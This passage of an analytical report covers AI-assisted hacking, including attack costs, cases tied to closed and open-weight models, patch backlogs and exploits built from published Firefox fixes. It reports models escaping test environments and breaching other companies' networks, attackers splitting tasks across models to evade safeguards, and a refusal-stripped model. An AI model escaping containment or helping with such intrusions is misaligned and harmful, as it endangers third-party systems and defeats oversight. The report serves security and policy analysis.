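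| Money and hardware | Somewhat, if the model needs fewer attempts |
| A target | Yes, an agent can check many machines for a known flaw |
| Delivery of the exploit | Yes for servers open to the internet, less if a victim must visit a website or open a file |
| Avoiding detection | Unclear, because the simulated networks have no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Profit from the access | Partly, a model can write demands and negotiate, but someone still has to collect the money |

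If an attacker has a one-in-two chance at each of four stages, the whole attack succeeds one time in sixteen. A model that guarantees success at one stage raises the chance to one in eight. A large gain on a benchmark can therefore produce a much smaller gain in completed attacks.

A modest improvement at every stage can matter more, and Saxe expects this kind of change in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thinks that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that a private AI agent could help with many tasks. One of his examples is the long scam in which a criminal befriends a victim over weeks before asking for money. Models could make such scams much more common without scoring higher on ExploitBench, because keeping up a convincing conversation isn't a hacking skill.

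Saxe also expects a black market to form around open models, with some criminals running them and selling access to others. Part of this market already exists. Axios reported in June that criminals buy malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen keys to AI services from each other, and a ransomware analyst told the outlet that they could now build their own versions with GLM-5.2.

### What an attack costs

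In July, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful attack. Martin notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Claude Mythos 5.

A low price per attempt doesn't necessarily mean a low price per successful break-in. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four models in July, and a low price is little use if the model never finishes. The $42 per run for Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to cover only the runs that succeeded, which were three in ten on the easier Doing Life network and one in ten on the harder one. If failed runs cost the same, each success cost about $140 on the easier network and $420 on the harder one.

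Sanabria suspects that a five-figure cost might deter attackers, and these sums are far below that. The sums leave out some expenses, since AISI supplied the target and, on the easier network, initial access to it. But at $42 an attempt, $10,000 pays for nearly 240 attempts, so an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred tries would still get about two victims.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to run a model privately. Saxe writes that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, Nvidia chips made for data centres. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash runs on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000, according to the programming blog jyn.dev. One user got about 20 tokens a second from a graphics card costing roughly $6,000. A Mac Studio desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for the model, starts at about $9,500.

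A long attack at 20 tokens a second is slow but feasible. The model probably reads most of the tokens in AISI's budget, and it can read much faster than it writes. If it writes 2% of 100 million tokens, the writing takes about 28 hours, plus reading time. The $6,000 graphics card costs as much as about 130 runs of GLM-5.2 at AISI's estimated price, so a criminal's main reason to buy the card is privacy.

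It is less clear how well the small model hacks. Jyn.dev had no cyber scores for GLM-5.3-Flash and assumed that it would do about as well as the full model or slightly worse. That may be optimistic, because DeepSeek's small V4 Flash never reached a full exploit in Lebovic's private test. Refusals are no obstacle, because a group called DealignAI has published a version with them removed, which it says refused none of 320 harmful requests in a test.

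### Attacks with closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its programming tool Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, people oversaw the campaign, but Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work on their own. The campaign took place months before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the model that GLM-5.2 later matched, so the hackers didn't need a model with the scores that alarmed people in 2026.

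The hacker in Addis Ababa also relied on closed models, and Google has seen many groups do the same on a smaller scale. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google repeatedly shut down attempts to misuse Gemini and reported that state-backed groups now treat language models as essential for researching and targeting victims.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's testing of its own models, not from a criminal. According to Booz Allen, one model found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that the attacker was a closed model and that the open-weight GLM-5.2 helped the defence.

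### Attacks with open-weight models

The most detailed account of an attacker using an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker, who goes by "knaithe", is a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai. They ran DeepSeek in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent and sent it instructions through Telegram.

In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent first targeted Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit and found 84 Langflow installations through a search engine for internet-connected machines. The exploit failed because it needed settings that the vulnerable target didn't have. The agent judged Langflow not worth more effort, compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a program for automating office work. It found 25,209 installations in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three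 ran vulnerable versions, but the exploit needed an upload form that worked without a login, and none of the three had one.

Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowly failed, because it would have got into targets with weaker settings. It estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes. That figure seems high for the roughly 40 machines the agent probed, and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks.

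The attacker, knaithe, did better working by hand than with the agent, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use to manage access to their networks, and running commands on 11 other servers. The agent also mistakenly exposed knaithe's entire home directory when it started a file server, sharing passwords for AI services, target lists and logs of the attacks. Unit 42 knows which model knaithe used only because of this mistake.

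The case is weaker evidence against publishing weights than it looks, because knaithe used DeepSeek through the developer's own service, where DeepSeek could have monitored the work and closed the account. Knaithe also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed knaithe towards the most permissive model. If so, safeguards on closed models do make some attackers switch, though knaithe switched to a poorly controlled service rather than a privately run copy of a model.

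A second campaign combined AI tools from two companies. According to Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, Claude Code ran commands and set up phishing sites, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote scripts, chose techniques and looked for alternatives when defences stopped an attack. Deepwatch, a security company, says that splitting the work let the attackers get round Western models' safeguards.

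But Claude Code is a harness that can run other companies' models, as Z.ai did when it tested GLM-5.3. The research that Security Affairs quotes calls DeepSeek "the underlying reasoning model", so the attack may not have involved a Claude model at all. Counting every appearance of Claude Code as a closed-model attack could therefore misclassify some cases.

### Attacks with an unknown model

One of these was the most serious case of the summer. From 1 to 4 July, hackers used a group of AI agents to attack government systems in Taiwan. The Israeli firm Dream, which discovered the operation, reported that the agents mapped 21 connected systems, gained control of 85 accounts and copied about 2,500 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that the agents later reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. The agents guessed passwords based on employees'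 identifiers and solved CAPTCHAs.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed AI-assisted attacks from overseas but said the agencies had successfully "handled" them, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes a ministry statement describing a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents. The numbers come from Dream alone. TechRadar points out that Dream published none of the technical traces that would let others check its work, and that it contradicted itself about whether the hackers had installed backdoors.

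Dream did not identify the model either. Its researchers found the hackers' archive of nearly 1,400 files online. The hackers had used the open-source frameworks Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, but an open-source framework can send requests to a closed model as easily as to an open one. Tenable lists DeepSeek among the tools that link this attack to two others, but does not show that it was the model used in Taiwan. CyberScoop reports that Dream also stressed that people have to adjust such a system carefully for it to work. The hackers were therefore probably not beginners.

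One of the other two attacks was knaithe's. In the third, which researchers call JADEPUFFER, an AI agent broke in through an older Langflow flaw and then carried out database extortion. When one of its steps failed, the agent found the cause and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds. Tenable's account doesn't name the model the agent used.

In 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Google had "high confidence" in the AI's role, according to the technology site Virtual Uncle. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, and the attackers planned to use it on a mass scale. Their tools included OpenClaw, but OpenClaw is a harness, so this again doesn't identify the model.

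| Case | Model | How investigators learned of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | closed: Claude | Anthropic uncovered the campaign | several of about 30 targets breached |
| Addis Ababa, reported June 2026 | closed: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | the hacker's own files | at least 14 companies breached |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | closed: OpenAI models | OpenAI was testing them | one company breached |
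| knaithe, May 2026 | open-weight: DeepSeek | files that the agent exposed | no breach by the agent, three data thefts by hand |
| Split campaign, 2026 | open-weight: DeepSeek V4-Pro, perhaps with Claude | recovered logs | espionage, extent unclear |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | unknown | – | 85 accounts taken over, by Dream's count |
| JADEPUFFER, by July 2026 | unknown | – | database extortion |
| Google's zero-day, 2026 | unknown | – | planned mass attack |

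### Why closed models dominate the list

The table seems to support Lambert's remark that public information ties most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. But closed developers can read their customers' sessions, which nobody can do when an attacker runs a private copy of an open model. Saxe compares using a closed model to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where guards can see every cell, because discovering a hacker's account also exposes their past targets and methods. Researchers identified the open models above only because they obtained the attackers' own files or logs.

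Suppose developers find and report one in ten campaigns that use their closed models, while researchers find and report one in a hundred that use privately run open models. If attackers ran equal numbers of each, the public record would contain ten closed-model cases for every open-model one. These rates are invented, but any large difference between them would distort the record in the same way. TeamT5, which studies these groups professionally, couldn't always tell which model a group had used.

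None of this means there are many hidden attacks with open models. Before GLM-5.2, attackers had a good reason to prefer closed models, which were better. Saxe thinks the monitoring kept many of them from using AI agents in earnest. If he is right, a capable open model would add new attackers as well as drawing existing ones away from closed models.

### Black October

In the second half of October, developers and researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software. The most disruptive were two in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security teams, Calif and Wiz, had each found both flaws with closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Auditors had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers didn't fix it, partly because nobody could work out how to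 exploit it.

The teams planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October. On 20 October, someone mentioned them on a programmers' forum, and PHP moved its emergency fix to the 21st. The Hacker News knew of no attacks when it published *PHP2Shell* (2026) that day, shortly before the fix. Silcock writes that attackers were already using the flaws by the time the fix came out. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early.

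Many website operators shut down their servers. The flaws affected Wikimedia, much of the British government and Japanese banking systems, but some of the disruption came from precautions rather than break-ins. Silcock also links to sceptics who considered the danger overblown. They argue that AI-written exploits often rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as the attacker already being able to place a file on the server.

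GitLab, a program that stores source code, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It let people without an account run their own code on versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026). An attacker soon tried to exploit it on the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The project rebuilt the server, then found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough because its copy of the programming language Ruby also had the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

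The events of October are good evidence that AI has made it easier to find and exploit serious flaws, but they show little about open-weight models. The teams that found the PHP flaws used closed models, and nobody has shown what the attackers used. An open model could certainly have helped the attackers, since GLM-5.3 had already built complete exploits on ExploitBench when given the patch, and Chainguard's early fixes gave attackers a patch to study.

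### Was Lambert right about GLM-5.3?

Lambert wrote on 6 October that little had visibly changed in the month or so since Z.ai published the weights. That was early to judge, because the known cases took weeks to become public. The Taiwan attack ended on 4 July and became public on 12 August, 39 days later. Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July, 84 days after Knaithe's recorded session on 7 May.

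GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August. If someone had used the model to attack a government that day, and researchers had been as quick as in the two investigations, the public would have learned of the attack between 6 October and 20 November. Lambert's post appeared on 6 October. Most cases probably take longer to become public, because researchers in both investigations had the attackers' own files.

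These delays seriously weaken the claim that GLM-5.3 changed little, but they matter less for Lambert's narrower point that it caused no sudden disaster. A private model hides which AI an attacker used, but people would still notice a closed hospital or a bank that can't make payments. The evidence therefore counts against an immediate catastrophe, but it is almost no help in judging whether attacks have gradually increased by, say, a third.

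By the end of October, Lambert reported that incident responders were overstretched and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions. He warned against reading much into the Binance case, since criminals have robbed such exchanges for years.

Individual attacks can't show whether higher scores mean more real attacks, because weeks with several serious attacks were common before AI too. In the days before 9 December, Martin's outlet, The Record, listed attacks on Australia's postal service, a maker of farm equipment and a large insurer, and a suspected ransomware attack that forced a Paris clinic to cancel nearly 150 operations. Only one victim on the list, the American Bar Association, blamed AI in the headline, and it didn't name the model. Counts of attacks and losses over many months would be more informative, especially if they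 compared industries that attackers can easily reach with AI agents to those they can't.

### Criminals who don't need new flaws

Sanabria doubts that better models will change much while old methods still work. In September he had seen no increase in zero-day use, and he explained that criminals do no more work than they have to. Years-old flaws still let them into plenty of companies. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, likewise argues that stolen passwords, phishing, neglected equipment and known vulnerabilities remain a bigger problem for most organisations than zero-days found by AI.

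The cases above mostly support them. The agents in Taiwan exploited weak passwords and badly configured login systems, and Tenable found no single catalogued vulnerability behind the campaign. Knaithe's agent looked for known flaws and downloaded other people's exploits. Tenable, which sells tools for finding such weaknesses, concluded that AI had changed the speed of these attacks but not their methods. For this kind of criminal, a model's ExploitBench score matters less than whether it can keep trying a known technique on thousands of machines.

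That is a reason to doubt that higher scores will lead directly to more zero-day attacks, but it isn't very reassuring. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a profit-seeking attacker who did this with a team of agents. Old flaws can also remain useful to attackers for a long time. On 20 October, about 884,000 internet servers reported a version of PHP too old to receive official fixes, 59% of those that reported a version. Some of these servers may not be vulnerable, but if October's flaws affect those versions, attackers could still be exploiting them years from now.

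The supply of known flaws is growing too. Attackers began exploiting a different GitLab vulnerability one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). Sanabria himself expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job, and the attackers in Google's case already thought a zero-day was worth the effort. If companies get better at fixing known flaws, more criminals will have a reason to look for new ones, and a model's skill at finding them will matter more.

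## How much time do defenders have?

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Around 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. For the 143 days in between, the partners could search their software for vulnerabilities with a tool that most criminals couldn't get. Anthropic restricted access to the model to create such a period, which Fasano and colleagues call a head start.

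A head start protects people only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would find later and the fixes reach users' machines in time. Models do seem to find many of the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery, in which different models find the same bug. This supports the case for a head start, but it also means that flaws won't stay secret for long, so the value of the head start depends mostly on how fast people can fix them.

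### From finding to installing

Someone has to find a flaw, check that it is real, report it, and write and ship a fix, and then users have to install the fix. Security researchers who report a flaw usually give the software's maintainers a deadline, after which the researchers publish the details. Anthropic's deadline has been 90 days.

If a partner had found a flaw on 7 April and reported it the same day, and the maintainers had taken the full 90 days, the fix would have come out on 6 July. Users would have had 53 days to install it before anyone could download GLM-5.3. On the same schedule, the fix for a flaw found on 1 June would have come out on 30 August, two days after the model became available to download.

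Users also take time to install fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the start of this process, and the same magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's. If users took three months to install the 6 July fix, they would not have been safe until early October. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months. That head start is therefore barely long enough for a flaw that defenders find at the very beginning.

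When there are many flaws, the slowest step also limits how many flaws maintainers can fix. If a team finds 600 flaws a week and maintainers can fix 20, a model that finds 1,200 a week won't increase the number fixed.

### What happened to the findings

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May, about six weeks after the start. Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. It still widened the search in June by inviting about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders early access to the company's strongest models.

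Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws now have fixes, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without announcing it (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). But Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count of the results. The count for 2 November comes from Anthropic (2026). For May, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) quotes the figures for reports and patches, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the number of candidates. The last column shows the average weekly increase.

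| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 640 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 150 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | about 23 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, but reports still arrive more than six times as fast as fixes. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is pessimistic because patches lag behind reports and some reports will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

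Findings also wait before they are reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by this route. Some of the other 4,100 or so are duplicates, but many are real flaws that Anthropic and the firms haven't had the capacity to report. Anthropic calls human review the slowest step, but its figures suggest that the maintainers are slower.

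Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who has tracked the project since April, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. He took the number from the status column of Anthropic's ledger. KIberblick compared the two figures and found that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. KIberblick thinks the harsh tone is explained by VulnCheck's business, which is selling data about vulnerabilities.

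Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited just 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws he attributes to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But a programme that fixed dangerous flaws before criminals found them would also produce a low number, so the figure doesn't show whether the programme worked.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected earlier that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details against it once Anthropic publishes them. Until then, outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are.

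### Why maintainers fall behind

One of the overloaded projects is curl, a free program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. In November, VulnCheck could count the results of 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine still awaited a decision. In May, according to KIberblick, Stenberg spent hours on five "confirmed" findings and ended up with one minor flaw.

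This does not contradict the firms' 94% confirmation rate, which covers only the findings they reviewed. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without that review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. In an analysis that KIberblick cites, maintainers also rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did, giving 51.3% of findings a high or critical rating, compared with Claude's 91.5%.

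KIberblick runs a small scanning project and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. KIberblick has an interest in saying so, and small batches are easier to handle, but the contrast with 12% suggests that sending fewer, well-checked reports could get a larger share of them fixed.

A well-staffed project can fix many bugs quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026.

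Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla doesn't normally check whether such a bug would be enough for a real attack. Usually it wouldn't be, because Firefox has several layers of protection.

Mozilla's special access to Mythos Preview helped, but so did having engineers to deal with the results. More than 100 people contributed code to its effort. Many of the 680 open-source projects in Anthropic's count have far fewer people, and together the projects released 629 fixes, an average of less than one each. Before Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla had also built a working system for testing and sorting bugs around Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, and had already used it to find many serious flaws.

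### A shorter deadline

Anthropic announced in November that it would cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Its reason is that someone else may discover a flaw while the original finder is keeping it quiet. For example, if someone else had a 10% chance of finding a given flaw in any month, the chance of that happening within three months would be 27%.

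Garrity reports that findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. He had warned that others would find and fix flaws that were left waiting. Such a sudden jump probably also reflects bookkeeping, so it isn't a good measure of how fast rediscovery is rising.

If maintainers can meet a 30-day deadline, it leaves more of the head start for installing fixes. If they can't, Anthropic will publish details of flaws that have no fix, which would help attackers. Anthropic admits the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project, and include a proposed patch where possible. Sending reports with tested patches would help more than finding flaws faster, because it reduces the work for maintainers, who are furthest behind.

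### Fixes that inform attackers

Every published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, so a project that fixes ten times as many flaws also reveals ten times as many to attackers. Whether attackers can exploit those flaws depends on how long the fixes take to reach users.

On average, the number of fixes that are public but not yet on users' machines equals the number published per day times the delay in days. If Mozilla published 25 fixes a month and each took four weeks to reach users, about 23 would be public but not yet installed at any time. At April's pace of 423 a month, the number would be about 99 even if each fix took only one week. Most of these fixes would be useless to an attacker by themselves, but an attacker can use a model to examine all of them for little money.

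*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested this danger with GLM-5.3. For each of six Firefox versions, the model received the browser, some simple tools and only the information public on the day of release. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told the model at the start to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the released version, then gave it no further help.

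GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, which together covered every day from 17 September to 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, but that included preliminary tests and an offline environment that reproduced past release days. An attacker targeting the current version would probably not need all of that.

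Neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise. The model combined several flaws, and when Firefox's protections stopped one approach, it identified the cause and tried another. Attacks on the most recent versions needed an unpublished flaw in addition to one revealed by a published fix.

Mozilla had been searching Firefox with Mythos Preview for months, yet an open-weight model still completed an attack using that unpublished flaw, which nobody had fixed. Programmers may have introduced the flaw after the main search, but in that case defenders have to keep searching as long as they keep changing the code, because a single head start doesn't protect later versions.

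The experiment took place offline, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could get victims to visit the page. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about as much but failed. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open model might work there. They make no claim about whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall.

Closed models could do this kind of work earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 18 Firefox patches into working exploits. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is not public. Keeping source code secret therefore offers less protection than it used to, at least against the strongest models. Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on Windows patches.

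Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, two days before Epoch AI published its full report. The fix should make similar attacks harder. Firefox and Chrome also now ship updates every week. The six versions in the experiment were each current for less than a week on average, but an attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still have had four or five days to use the result.

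Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes out of the public code until they are ready to ship, and getting them to users faster. They also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Mozilla already keeps its detailed bug reports private for months, but that doesn't hide the code that fixes the bugs. Many open-source projects would have to change how they work to hold back fixes, since volunteers normally review each other's changes in public.

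### Open models on the defenders' side

Defenders can regain some of this time by using open-weight models, which tend to cost less than closed models of similar capability. A company that runs one on its own servers can also search its code for flaws without a provider's filters interrupting the work or outsiders seeing what it finds.

Developers are also building tools for this work. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Z.ai launched a scanning service called OpenVuln with GLM-5.3, according to traeai. Its customers give up the privacy of running a model locally, because Z.ai's service handles both their code and the list of flaws.

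But a volunteer maintainer who already has dozens of reports to check gains little from a free tool that produces more. Open models will help such a maintainer mainly if they can weed out false reports, write patches and test them. This seems realistic, since the two commercial agents in BountyBench patched far more flaws than they exploited, and the researchers' own agents did about equally well at both. Somebody would still have to decide whether a change is safe to ship.

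### Z.ai's own findings

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, or about nine per project. Anthropic's count of reported flaws averages between seven and eight per project. Z.ai's total doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities maintainers confirmed or fixed. If maintainers patched Z.ai's findings at the same rate as Anthropic's, about 300 would have fixes.

The number of findings can also fall sharply once people check them. Blanco cites the CyberGym paper, in which 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed zero-days. Many crashes come from the same bug, and others are harmless. Z.ai's findings may have gone through more checking, but 2,436 and 629 still aren't comparable, because one counts discoveries and the other counts fixes.

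The first security partners to get GLM-5.3 had it only about two weeks before Z.ai published the weights. Even Anthropic's new 30-day deadline is more than twice as long, so most maintainers who learned of a flaw at the start of those two weeks would still have been working on it when the weights came out. The head start could help a few well-staffed partners, but hardly anyone who depended on software maintained by volunteers.

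China's rules on reporting flaws raise another question about these findings. Since September 2021, product makers have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Others who find flaws are only encouraged to report them. The rules also forbid giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

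Z.ai can therefore report flaws to foreign maintainers, and it has no duty to tell the ministry about flaws in other people's software. But a Chinese company that uses one of the 269 projects in a product has to tell the ministry within two days of learning about a flaw in that project. The Chinese government could then know about the flaw long before most users have the fix, and state hackers could exploit it if the information reached them. The same can happen when a Chinese manufacturer hears of a flaw that Anthropic or Mozilla found, so these rules are a reason to fix all shared software quickly.

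### The next head start

If the forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right, open-weight models will match today's best closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, sometime in 2027. Organisations whose security now withstands every open model would have months to prepare for one that could get past it.

A lag of four to seven months is long enough for one or two 90-day patching deadlines, or four to seven 30-day ones. But those deadlines are for fixing known flaws, and Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, had none. Defenders would have to search such a network for unknown flaws with a closed model before attackers get an open one of the same strength. Many defenders can't, because developers decide who may use the closed models.

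Defenders who enter 2027 with thousands of unresolved vulnerability reports will have to deal with those as well as whatever stronger models find. Each generation of models gives defenders a new head start, but they lose part of it if they begin by working through reports left over from the previous generation.

### Machines that never get the fix

The head start has no value for equipment that nobody updates. Publishing fixes can even make the equipment's owner worse off. For example, a hospital scanner that includes an old image library is fairly safe as long as nobody knows about a flaw in the library. When the library's maintainers publish a fix, anyone can study it to learn about the flaw, but the scanner still runs the old code.

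Anthropic accepts that critical infrastructure and flaws in shared technical standards often need longer than its new deadlines of 30 or 45 days, so it plans to agree on separate schedules with the companies involved. Mantell and Stewart note that phone operating systems and router software have patch gaps too. A browser can update itself overnight, but many people have never updated a router and wouldn't know how.

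Even when software updates itself, some users don't get fixes right away. Firefox has more than 200 million users. If half of the users without a fix installed it each week, more than 12.5 million would still lack it after four weeks. Updates probably spread faster than that for Firefox and much more slowly for most other products. Machines cut off from updates stay vulnerable no matter how much time passes.

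*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws. Old equipment is an obvious target, and much of it is reachable from the internet. In October, hundreds of thousands of web servers still reported outdated versions of PHP.

Owners of such equipment can disconnect it from the internet, restrict which machines may contact it, or replace it. Makers of newer products can design them so that one flaw isn't enough for an attacker to break in. For example, Mozilla changed a part of Firefox that years of bug reports had shown to be weak. When it later searched the browser with AI models, it saw many attempts to break through that part fail. Such a change blocks a whole class of attacks, including ones that use flaws nobody has found yet. It doesn't depend on fixing flaws before the next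 open-weight model comes out, but the maker has to build it in before selling the product.

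## What governments and developers can do

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. It found too little evidence of danger to justify limits, and recommended monitoring the models so that the government could act later. At the time, the government relied mostly on voluntary promises from companies. A few days earlier, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that Apple had joined 15 other companies in making these promises.

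Since then, open-weight models have become able to build working exploits, which is the kind of evidence the NTIA was waiting for. The strongest open-weight models also now come from Z.ai and Moonshot, which are not American, so an American limit on publishing weights would cover only developers of weaker models. In July 2024 it would have covered Meta, which had just published Llama 3.1, then the strongest open-weight model.

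### Testing before release

On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the consultancy EY. Under an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get the model. The order cannot be used to require a licence for publishing models.

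The White House showed companies a testing framework that left out open-weight models at a meeting on 4 August, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the details come from unnamed people who knew about it. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days after the meeting.

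Governments can test Chinese models, but they have mostly published their results after the weights were released. The release date for Kimi K3's weights comes from the news site Forkast.

| Model | Weights | Published government test | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | AISI and CAISI, July | two to six weeks after |
| Kimi K3 | due 27 July | joint assessment, 23 July | four days before |
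| GLM-5.3 | about 28 August | CAISI, 17 September | about three weeks after |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | AISI, 8 December | one to five weeks after |

Even the Kimi K3 assessment could only warn people, since neither government had the power to stop Moonshot. Tests of closed American models are more useful as warnings because open-weight models lag behind them by months. According to Martin, AISI says this lag "gives advance notice" of what everyone will be able to download.

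A test could do more when the developer is American and hasn't yet published the model's weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a misconfigured test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption for open-weight models would let that version skip the review, even though Meta couldn't withdraw the weights once they were published.

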